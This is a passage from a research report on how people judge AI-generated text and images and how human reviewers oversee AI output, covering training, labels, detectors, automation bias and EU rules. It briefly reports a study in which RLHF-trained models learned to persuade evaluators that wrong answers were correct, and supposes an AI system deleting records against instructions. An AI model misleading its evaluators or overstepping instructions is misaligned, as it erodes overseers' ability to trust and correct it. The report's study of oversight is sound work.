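A simple example shows how convergence would weaken such a cue. Suppose a word appears in 40% of AI articles and 5% of human ones, and half of all articles are AI-generated. A reader who sees the word can be 89% sure that the article is AI. If authors pick up the word until it appears in 20% of human articles, the figure drops to 67%:

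| | Before convergence | After convergence |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles with the word | 40% | 40% |
| Human articles with the word | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that an article with the word is AI | 89% | 67% |
| d′ of a reader who relies only on this word | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| c of the same reader | +0.95 | +0.55 |

A reader who keeps using the word as a sign of AI will catch as many AI articles as before but will wrongly accuse four times as many human authors. The criterion also moves towards "AI-generated", as if the reader had become more suspicious, although their rule has not changed.

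Combining cues offers some protection. Before convergence, the word was eight times as common in AI articles as in human ones, and afterwards only twice as common. Three unrelated cues that are each twice as common in AI text are together as informative as the word was before convergence, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. This may be why the majority vote stayed accurate when Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to avoid the usual giveaways. The readers mentioned vocabulary less often and found other signs, such as people introduced too regularly as "Dr" or "Prof", but they also became less sure of their answers.

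Readers who mistake human writing for AI output may falsely accuse the writer. In the test with university lecturers, the lecturers mistook 36% of human texts for AI. If 20% of the essays in a class were AI-generated and a lecturer flagged essays at the rates found in that test, 72% of the flagged essays would be by honest students. For a skilled reader with the error rates from the later batches by Russell and colleagues, that share would fall to 22%. Lecturers would presumably want more certainty before accusing a student than before labeling a text in an experiment, so the true share should be lower.

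Software has made similar mistakes. *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text* (2025) describes a test by Liang and colleagues in which seven early detectors wrongly marked over 61% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, although they were very accurate on essays by native speakers. Newer detectors can be much better. Pangram, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged just 2% of the human articles collected by Russell and colleagues. But those were professionally edited pieces from US publications, so Pangram's result and the skilled readers' low error rates are weak evidence of how accurately either would judge the work of students writing in a second language.

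*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which readers suspect that an AI wrote the book, including reviews of books about AI. The study does not establish whether these readers recognised AI writing or misjudged a human author. Readers of books about AI may well be better judges than most, since many of them probably use chatbots, but a reviewer's confidence is not good evidence that the book is AI-generated. The four less experienced readers in the experiment by Russell and colleagues were also confident, and they labelled about half of the human-written articles as AI.

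### What longer studies of chatbot use have measured

Nearly all of these experiments compare different people or different texts at one point in time, but Loth and colleagues looked for change as participants judged more texts. Participants became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 texts, then less accurate after about 30, when they also answered "fake" more often. The researchers attribute the decline to tiredness, but fewer than a quarter of participants judged more than 22 texts, so it may partly reflect who chose to continue.

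*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a much longer experiment, in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. The participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with a chatbot, or about 11 per person per day. The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The study's main results can't show whether a month of chatbot use changes how people judge whether a text is AI-generated or whether its claims are true, because none of these outcomes measures those judgments.

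A trial of this length could answer the question if participants also judged a mix of human and AI texts at the start and end, and one group used no chatbot.

In the study by Denecke and Gabarron, people who had never asked a chatbot for medical advice trusted the answers slightly more than those who had, by 0.25 points out of 7, but the difference could be due to chance. Even a reliable difference would not show whether using chatbots makes people warier or whether wary people use them differently. Following the same people for months would help, but chatbots also improve over that time, and people may trust them more because their answers are better. Asking people to rate the same kinds of right and wrong answers at each stage would show whether they had become better judges or just more trusting.

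## Whether practice, warnings and labels make people better judges

Lessons, warnings and labels may raise people's d′ or only shift c towards "AI-generated". Evaluations that report only accuracy can't show which.

### Learning to look for flaws

Most training for images teaches people to look for flaws that generators leave behind, such as mismatched earrings or waxy skin. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports the most encouraging result. After training, 32 US intelligence analysts had higher sensitivity (d′, p = 0.003) without a reliable change in response bias (c). They had spent half an hour with an expert who showed them 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones. The real images had ordinary defects, such as compression marks, to keep analysts from taking every oddity as proof of AI. The expert also warned them against relying too much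 on any single cue.

The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 points overall and by 14.2 points on real images, but these figures measure the difference in difficulty between its two image sets, not the effect of the training. Half of the analysts saw the sets in the opposite order from the others, and the figures come from subtracting one group's gain from the other's. Both groups had the lesson, so the subtraction cancels out its effect. The 14.2-point figure therefore can't show that this training differs from earlier kinds that made people reject more real images.

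Averaging the two groups' gains instead gives about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones, or 5.5 overall. The d′ result doesn't change, because it already averages over both orders. However, every group had a lesson, so some of the gain may come from practice on the first 40 images.

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) recruited 664 people, including 283 super-recognisers, and gave some participants about five minutes of training. The training covered flaws in six faces generated by StyleGAN3 and included feedback on ten practice answers. The test followed immediately.

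McGuire, Nightingale and Taylor at Lancaster University tested a tutorial on flaws in faces generated by GANs and diffusion models (*AI Synthesised Faces*). In their preliminary results, trained participants got 62% right and untrained participants 55%. The table compares judgments with and without training, and some of its percentages are approximate because they are calculated from published averages of d′ and c.

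| Participants | AI items called AI | Real items called AI | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | +0.36 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 37% → 36% | +0.71 |
| Other people in the same experiment | 31% → 51% | 46% → 51% | +0.42 |
| Lancaster participants | 55% → 77% | 44% → 65% | +0.08 (not reliable) |

The Lancaster tutorial mostly made people more inclined to call faces AI-generated, and their response bias (c) fell from 0.01 to −0.56. Accuracy still rose, probably because most of the test faces were AI-generated. If the test had equal numbers of real, GAN and diffusion faces, the rates in the table would give accuracy of about 55% without the tutorial and 63% with it, very close to the published scores. If half of the faces had been real, accuracy would have stayed at about 56%.

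Training did make the super-recognisers better at telling AI faces from real ones. In a second test, which showed a real and an AI face side by side, trained super-recognisers picked the AI face 64% of the time and untrained ones 54%. A general tendency to answer "AI" cannot explain this difference, because every pair contained exactly one AI face.

Without training, the other participants did worse than guessing, because the StyleGAN3 faces looked more real to them than photographs did. Training brought them to a d′ of −0.07 and a c of almost exactly 0, which is about what random guessing would produce. They may have learned to distrust their impression of which faces looked real without learning to tell the two kinds apart. Both groups also spent nearly twice as long on each face after training, so closer looking may explain part of the improvement.

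Written advice alone seems to help little. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which people who received tips about flaws did not reliably outperform those who received none. Feedback may help more, since it shows people when they have wrongly rejected a real face. Nightingale and Farid's training, which raised accuracy, also included feedback.

### Whether the gains last and carry over

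Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, ran the longest follow-up. They tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five generators. Some participants took a general lesson on the flaws of all five, with a five-minute video and ten practice questions. The others took a shorter lesson on the one generator in their test. The table gives accuracy on single images before and after each lesson:

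| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (a newer GAN) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5's image generator | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

After the general lesson, people mistook more real photographs for fakes in the tests with StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5. The specific lessons caused no reliable increase in this error. The images shown before and after the lessons were different and may have differed in difficulty, but for each generator both groups saw the same images, so the comparison between lessons is fair.

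This is awkward for public education because people scrolling through a feed don't know which generator made a picture. They could use only the general lesson, which also made people doubt real photographs.

Five months later, 342 participants took the test again without another lesson. Accuracy had not fallen reliably in any of 20 comparisons, and scores on new images from the same generator were similar. With about 34 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest loss, and a third of the original participants had dropped out. Seeing AI images in daily life during those five months may also have helped keep scores up, and there was no untrained comparison group to check this. Even so, a large and general loss seems unlikely.

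None of these experiments reports a test on a generator that was missing from the training. Guo and colleagues' inventory of flaws gives some reason to expect that the training would carry over poorly to other generators. More than half of the StyleGAN2 faces with earrings had a mismatched pair or a similar inconsistency, while the researchers found none among the GPT-5 faces. Someone who had learned to check earrings would find nothing wrong with a GPT-5 face and might take that as a sign of a real photograph. One of the skilled readers of AI text had a similar problem with articles by Claude, which that reader had never used.

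### Warnings and literacy lessons

A warning that AI can produce convincing fakes is unlikely to raise d′ because it gives people no cues to look for. Tulin and colleagues tested a disinformation video that slightly increased doubt about all news. Its viewers had a d′ of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who watched nothing. Most viewers wrote that the video had scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

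Earlier experiments had similar results. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) cites two in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of both real and fake videos. Tulin and colleagues cite research in which common measures against misinformation also lowered belief in true news.

Supporters of such measures can reply that the measures often reduce belief in false items more than in true ones. Facebook's tips for spotting false news had this effect, although *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* notes that the benefit did not last.

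However, a wider gap between true and false items doesn't prove better judgment. Suppose readers believe 84% of true items and 50% of false ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 1. If they become more suspicious without getting any better at telling the two apart, those shares might fall to 76% and 38%. The gap grows from 34 to 38 points, but d′ is still 1.

The harm from general doubt depends on how common false items are. If 50 of 1,000 items are false and a warning lowers belief in every item by four percentage points, readers will reject 2 more false items and 38 more true ones. That could still be worthwhile if the false items are messages from fraudsters and the true ones are minor news. A warning just before a bank transfer therefore makes more sense than a warning about everything online.

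Some researchers have tried the opposite of a warning, reassuring readers that most news stories are reliable. Tulin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people recognised false news better than true news, so there is room to improve how well people recognise true news.

### AI labels and belief in unlabelled posts

A label gives viewers evidence about one item, so it can correct their judgment of its authenticity even if their skill stays the same. But people also tend to treat the label as a judgment of whether the item is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports the effect in its title from an experiment that used a text article and a probability sample of UK adults.

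Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that this habit has drawbacks. They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the EU and the US and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half of the images were AI-generated, and half of the claims paired with each kind of image were false. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third group saw some wrong labels.

People rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images had an AI label and 82.1% when they had none. But those who saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI images and believed more false claims with ordinary photographs. Labels would therefore make people more likely to believe an old photograph passed off as showing a new event, because it carries no AI label.

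People were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (d′ = 0.41) than without them (d′ = 0.47). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and response bias (c) did not change. Labels could not help people judge truth in this experiment because AI images accompanied true and false claims equally often. If AI images mostly illustrate false claims in a real feed, relying on labels would work better there than it did here.

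Participants relied on the labels without fully trusting them. In the group with correct labels, 67% thought they had noticed an unlabeled AI image, although there were none.

The extra belief in unlabelled posts resembles the small effect that Pawelczyk and colleagues found for unlabelled images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar effect of credibility warnings, which persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an experiment with AI labels on headlines in which this effect did not appear, so it may not occur everywhere.

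### Records of where a file came from

Platforms can label AI images reliably only if they know where the files came from. The main standard for recording this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or generator that supports the standard attaches a signed record to each file. The record can name the tool, the author and later edits. Software can use the signature to detect tampering with the record, but a screenshot doesn't include the record, and some platforms remove it from uploads. A valid record also doesn't show that an image's caption is true.

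Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the C2PA provenance standard to help identify AI content, and YouTube uses it to mark some videos as "captured with a camera". *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), however, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI-provenance signals received a label. Platforms had labelled 33% of a separate sample of deepfakes identified by experts.

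Viewers can reasonably trust an unlabelled image slightly more than they would without labels, even when a platform labels only some AI-generated images. If 30% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, an unlabelled image has a 22% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 30% without labels.

### What people do with a detector's answer

Detection software can check files that carry no record. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, asked 292 people in the UK to judge ten images each, then showed them a detector's verdict and let them change their answers. Participants changed 34% of their answers about less realistic images and 41% about more realistic ones. They were more likely to switch if they had been unsure, were younger or had a positive view of AI.

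The detector was right about every image, because the researchers had chosen it for its accuracy on that set. Following its verdict therefore always helped, and the experiment can't show what happens when a detector is wrong.

The value of a fallible detector depends on how often it is right when it disagrees with the user. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. A detector with 85% accuracy will be right in 79% of their disagreements, but one with 64.5% accuracy will be right in only 55%. LeeYouk measured both accuracies for a single detector, 85% on fully generated images and 64.5% on partly edited ones.

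LeeYouk built this detector into a prototype feed where creators could also explain how and why they had used AI. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with images about the US-Iran conflict. Fourteen viewers said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image, and 12 believed the system could identify AI content accurately. But the detector could catch every AI image in the test, so viewers never saw it miss one. The study also did not measure whether viewers' judgments improved.

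Creators made mistakes in their own statements. One selected "audio cleanup" for three still images, and only 6 of the 15 creators marked nearly all of a fully generated picture as AI. Viewers were fairly comfortable with the disclosure on an AI image of a world leader, rating it 3.53 out of 5, but rated their trust in the image's authenticity at only 1.73, a sensible response to learning that a picture is AI-generated.

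### Judging as a group

Online groups can pool what their members notice. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people discuss whether pictures and videos are AI-generated. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours along with the group's overall opinion.

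On 285 such posts, the group was right 72.3% of the time. It labeled 80% of the AI items and 33% of the real items as AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of −0.20. Posters who want to challenge the group probably choose real items that look fake, so people may mistake fewer real items for AI in an ordinary feed.

Over almost a year of forum records, the odds that the group would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007). The group also seemed to identify more AI items correctly over time, though that trend narrowly missed significance. The analysis found no reliable decline in accuracy, although the paper's introduction says there was one. The group seems to have become more suspicious with little change in skill. However, members and posts changed over the year, so this does not show that individuals became more suspicious. If real items became harder to recognize,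 that could explain the rise in false alarms, but not the possible rise in correctly identified AI items.

Majority voting helped the skilled readers of AI text because they made different mistakes, but it makes a group more likely to be wrong when its members tend to make the same mistake. If each of 25 people, judging independently, has a 45% chance of recognising a particular photograph as real, a majority will recognise it only 31% of the time.

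Something like this may have happened on the forum. When three commenters gave reasons for their answers, the majority was right on only 45% of posts, and it mostly erred by calling real items AI. When four or more gave reasons, the majority was right on 85% of posts. These figures come from only 20 and 27 posts respectively, so the difference is uncertain.

A group can also succeed because one member finds the original. Elmas found that 3.9% of individual comments cited an outside source, such as an earlier copy found through an image search, compared with 20.6% of the bot's summaries of discussions. Most of those summaries came from posts without a verified answer, so the study can't show how much such sources improved accuracy.

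### Which measures improve discrimination and which spread doubt

Training can raise d′, at least on generators the lessons cover. Showing people real images with harmless defects, as the analysts' expert did, may keep them from rejecting more real images, but no experiment has tested this by varying only the examples. Tutorials about flaws can also make people more suspicious without making them much better at telling real from fake, as happened at Lancaster, and general warnings seem to do this more consistently.

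Provenance records and accurate detectors add evidence about an item, so they can improve decisions without making people better at recognizing AI output on their own. AI labels can help people judge authenticity in the same way, but they can slightly mislead people about whether a claim is true.

Marking real photographs could help people believe genuine evidence without making them suspicious of everything else. But once the marks become common, viewers may start to doubt real photographs that lack them, including pictures from older cameras and screenshots of genuine files. None of these experiments tested that trade-off.

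## What shifted judgment means for people who oversee AI

Human oversight here means that a person checks an AI system's output and can reject it. A programmer who approves AI-written code does this, and so does a doctor who decides whether a spot marked by an AI matters. This task differs from spotting fakes, which is a judgment of authenticity. The reviewer already knows that the output came from an AI and must judge its credibility, meaning whether it is right.

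Signal detection theory still applies. The signal is now an error in the output, so d′ measures how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, and a positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving.

### How more errors can pass without any loss of skill

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and starts with a neutral criterion. After months of mostly correct output, the reviewer's c has risen to 0.8, while d′ is the same. The lower rows of the table assume 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error:

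| | Neutral criterion (c = 0) | After months of good output (c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that pass | 23% | 52% |
| Correct outputs wrongly flagged | 23% | 6% |
| Number of errors that pass | 23 | 52 |
| Number of correct outputs wrongly flagged | 204 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 47% |

More than twice as many errors now pass, yet the reviewer seems to have improved. The total number of wrong decisions of both kinds falls from 227 to 107, so accuracy rises from 77% to 89%. Colleagues will also find the reviewer's objections justified more often.

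Whether the change is harmful depends on what errors cost. If passing an error is k times as bad as flagging a correct output, and p is now the share of outputs that are wrong, the earlier formula for the best criterion becomes

c = ln((1 − p)/(kp)) / d′

When 10% of outputs are wrong, a criterion (c) of 0.8 is best if missing an error is about 2.7 times as bad as raising a false alarm (k = 2.7). A neutral criterion is best if missing an error is 9 times as bad (k = 9). The relaxed reviewer's criterion may therefore suit advertising copy but be too lenient for drug doses, where a missed error can do much more harm.

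These numbers are invented. No study covered in this report has tracked reviewers' d′ and c over months of exposure to AI output, so the case for such a shift rests on research in other fields.

### Rare targets and reliable machines

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for targets that are rarely present. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

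*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people leaned much more towards answering "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ did not change reliably. The worked example shows the same pattern. The shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the average is probably too high.

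In the laboratory, the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Without feedback it sometimes disappeared, and in tasks where people sorted items into categories it could reverse, so that they counted more and more things as targets. Few reviewers of AI output learn whether each decision was right, so their shift may be smaller. But a reviewer whose approvals never seem to cause trouble is also getting a kind of feedback, which encourages further approvals.

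People may also miss rare targets because they stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, from an experiment with 60 people. The two explanations predict different false alarm rates. A reviewer who kept a neutral criterion but read only 62% of outputs, approving the rest unread, would miss 52% of errors, as in the example. But this reviewer would flag 14% of correct outputs instead of 6%, and the measured d′ would fall to about 1. An employer who knew both the miss rate and the false alarm rate could tell whether reviewers needed a stricter standard or a lighter workload.

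Research on automation suggests the same. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and complacency is monitoring a machine too little to notice its failures. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* summarises Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's account, in which a lack of attention is central to both, and both tend to increase under high workload. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. It also describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when a machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand.

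A more reliable AI can be safer even if its reviewer becomes less careful. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors the reviewer misses rises from 23% to 52%, the number of missed errors falls from 23 to about 10 in every 1,000 outputs. The remaining errors would have to be more than twice as harmful on average to cancel the gain, which is possible because the errors a good system still makes may be the subtle ones.

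### Adopting an AI's wrong answers

Experiments with chatbots measure automation bias more directly, though within a single session. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

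In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised confidence by about 12 points out of 100, although around half of its answers were wrong. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, participants who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender".

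Rejecting the chatbot's answer is like flagging an error, so the published rates can be converted into approximate values of d′ and c:

| Participants who consulted the chatbot | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 7% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 20% | 12% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 42% | 8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

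Because half of the answers were wrong, the best c would have been about 0 if both kinds of mistake were equally bad. Participants were much more inclined to accept answers than to reject them, perhaps because the chatbots they knew were usually right. Paying them for correct answers and telling them each time whether they were right mainly improved their ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so they could evidently check more carefully when they had a reason to. But they probably consulted the chatbot most on puzzles they found hard, so the low d′ values partly reflect puzzles they could not have solved anyway.

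Reviewers also need to be able to say that they don't know, so that someone better informed can decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people questions about tiny details in films, nearly all of which the AI got wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could ask one. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

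In a later experiment, small rewards and penalties helped a little, raising the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI from 2% to 8%. Among people who faced the same stakes without AI, the share was 41%. Displaying the advice automatically had about the same effect as letting people ask for it. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions on which the AI would fail, so their results show that people defer to bad advice but don't show whether deferring is usually a mistake.

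### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence about sustained use comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on live video. After that, the centres used the software on some days and switched it off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

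The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction of AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) held up when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

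Critics offer other explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the job when a tool reliably does one part. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as generating a hypothesis.

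Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline without AI, although the study covered one centre and its team included developers of the software.

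The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible, because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size. The Polish doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, no less often than before, so they may mostly have missed small growths that the Norwegian measure leaves out.

These studies all measured what doctors find without AI, not how well they check its output. This matters for oversight because a reviewer who has lost the skill of finding growths cannot recognise the AI's mistakes. Without false alarm rates, even a real fall in detection could mean that doctors had become more reluctant to call something a growth, rather than worse at telling growths from normal tissue (a lower d′).

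### Code review under growing volume

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level, and requests to undo a change rose to 1.4 times theirs. The share of changes that developers later undid therefore fell by about a fifth.

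This gives no sign that reviewers had begun carelessly approving bad code. AI-written pull requests even attracted more comments, which suggests that people were engaging with them. But undone changes are a crude measure that misses many defects. Reviewers could not keep up, and late in the study the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review.

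*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often pull requests in public AI research code projects were formally reviewed by someone other than the author. For requests with no trace of AI, the rate stayed at about 80%. For those with traces of AI, it was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Among people who submit very large numbers of requests, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

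Oversight can thus fail before anyone judges the work. If people review only 30% of a contributor's changes, and errors are equally common in the rest, they will miss at least 70% of the errors, however good they are at reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no evidence that using AI to help with reviewing eliminated the difficulty of keeping up with the volume.

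The company and project records cover change over time, but they track what reviewers did rather than how well they judged. To calculate d′ and c, the researchers would need code whose errors they already knew.

### When human approval trains the model

Reviewers' mistakes can also shape the AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reviewers rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. If they approve wrong answers that are well written, training rewards persuasive writing as well as accuracy, and persuasive writing may be easier to learn when the questions are hard.

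*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, found this in question answering and programming. Models trained in the usual way learned to persuade evaluators that wrong output was correct. For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. It became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. Its explanations for correct answers were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves unsure.

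That was two years ago, and the models were much weaker than today's. Developers now widely use automatic checks as rewards in mathematics and programming. Where such checks exist, they remove the evaluator's bias toward fluent answers. Advice, summaries and long reports mostly have no such check, so human ratings, or models trained to predict those ratings, still matter for them.

Sustained exposure could make the problem worse. An evaluator whose criterion drifts from 0 to 0.8 approves 52% of wrong answers instead of 23%, and the next model is trained on those approvals. None of these studies tested this loop, which is an inference from their separate findings.

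### Reviewers who trust too little

A reviewer can also drift toward rejecting too much. With a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.8, only 6% of errors pass, but the reviewer rejects 52% of correct outputs. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the reviewer rejects about 470 of them, and colleagues with deadlines will try to bypass the reviewer.

Researchers on automation call the neglect of a useful machine "disuse". The sorting experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe suggest one way something similar could happen. As real errors become rare and nobody confirms the reviewer's decisions, the reviewer may begin to count harmless oddities as errors. The evaluators who doubted correct answers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had more reason to, since the explanations were poor.

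Distrust may do the most harm after an incident. Suppose an employee reports that an AI system deleted records against instructions and submits a log and a screenshot as evidence. Both are easy to fabricate, which gives a manager who doesn't want to stop a profitable system a reason to doubt them. Research on the liar's dividend makes this plausible, but those studies covered politicians and voters, not safety reports. Signed logs stored outside the team's control would help, as would trying to reproduce the behaviour.

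### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer prevents a reviewer from copying it, but it offers limited protection. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with a biased network and Farooq and de Vreese's with a detector, people answered first and the machine still influenced them. Neither experiment had a group that saw the machine's answer first, so the size of any benefit is unknown. The method is also time-consuming, because the reviewer has to do the work that the AI was meant to save. Using it only on a random sample of outputs would take less time.

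Planting errors for reviewers to find has better support. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding known targets, with feedback, helped them find more of the real targets and did not reliably increase false alarms. A further experiment suggested that the added targets helped by making targets seem more common.

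However, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Planted errors for AI review would therefore have to match the current model's mistakes, which change with each new model. The planted targets were also frequent, with two for every real one. Earlier attempts had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, inserted test cases did no better than having a second person read each scan, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

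Even if planted errors do not improve reviewers' performance, they make it possible to measure the share of errors that reviewers miss. With 50 planted errors, chance would seldom move the measured miss rate by more than about 14 percentage points, so a rise from 23% to 52% would be obvious. Adding outputs known to be correct would also give the false alarm rate, which makes it possible to calculate d′ and c. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the output.

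Feedback needs care because it can help or hurt people's accuracy. It helped the puzzle solvers in the study by Shaw and Nave, where about half of the AI's answers were wrong, but it made people miss more in searches for rare targets. Both results make sense if feedback teaches people how common errors or targets are. In a job where 98% of outputs are fine, accurate feedback would then mostly teach reviewers to approve, unless planted errors made errors more common.

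Independent checks don't rely on the reviewer's alertness. If software tests catch 70% of errors, and their misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, the share of errors that get through falls from 52% to 16%. Adding a second reviewer with the same skill and criterion instead would lower it to 27% at best, and less far if both reviewers tend to overlook the same things. In a formal proof, a program verifies every logical step, so confident wording doesn't affect the result. A person must still decide whether the tests or the proven statement cover what users need, and tests written by the same AI may repeat its misunderstanding. Automatic checks can also protect sound work from a reviewer who distrusts it.

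Rotating reviewers is the least tested of these ideas. Shorter shifts might help if people miss errors because their minds wander. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of performance with and without it. Doctors at the Polish centres had something close to this practice, though unplanned, because they worked without AI in almost half of the examinations after its introduction. If the fall in detection was a real effect of AI, this much unaided work did not prevent it.

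### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education, so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system where appropriate. Those people must also be able to remain aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much ("automation bias"). For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions.

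These duties do not apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* listed Article 14 among the requirements that the Commission proposed to postpone, and the amending law is now in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Obligations for AI in regulated products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

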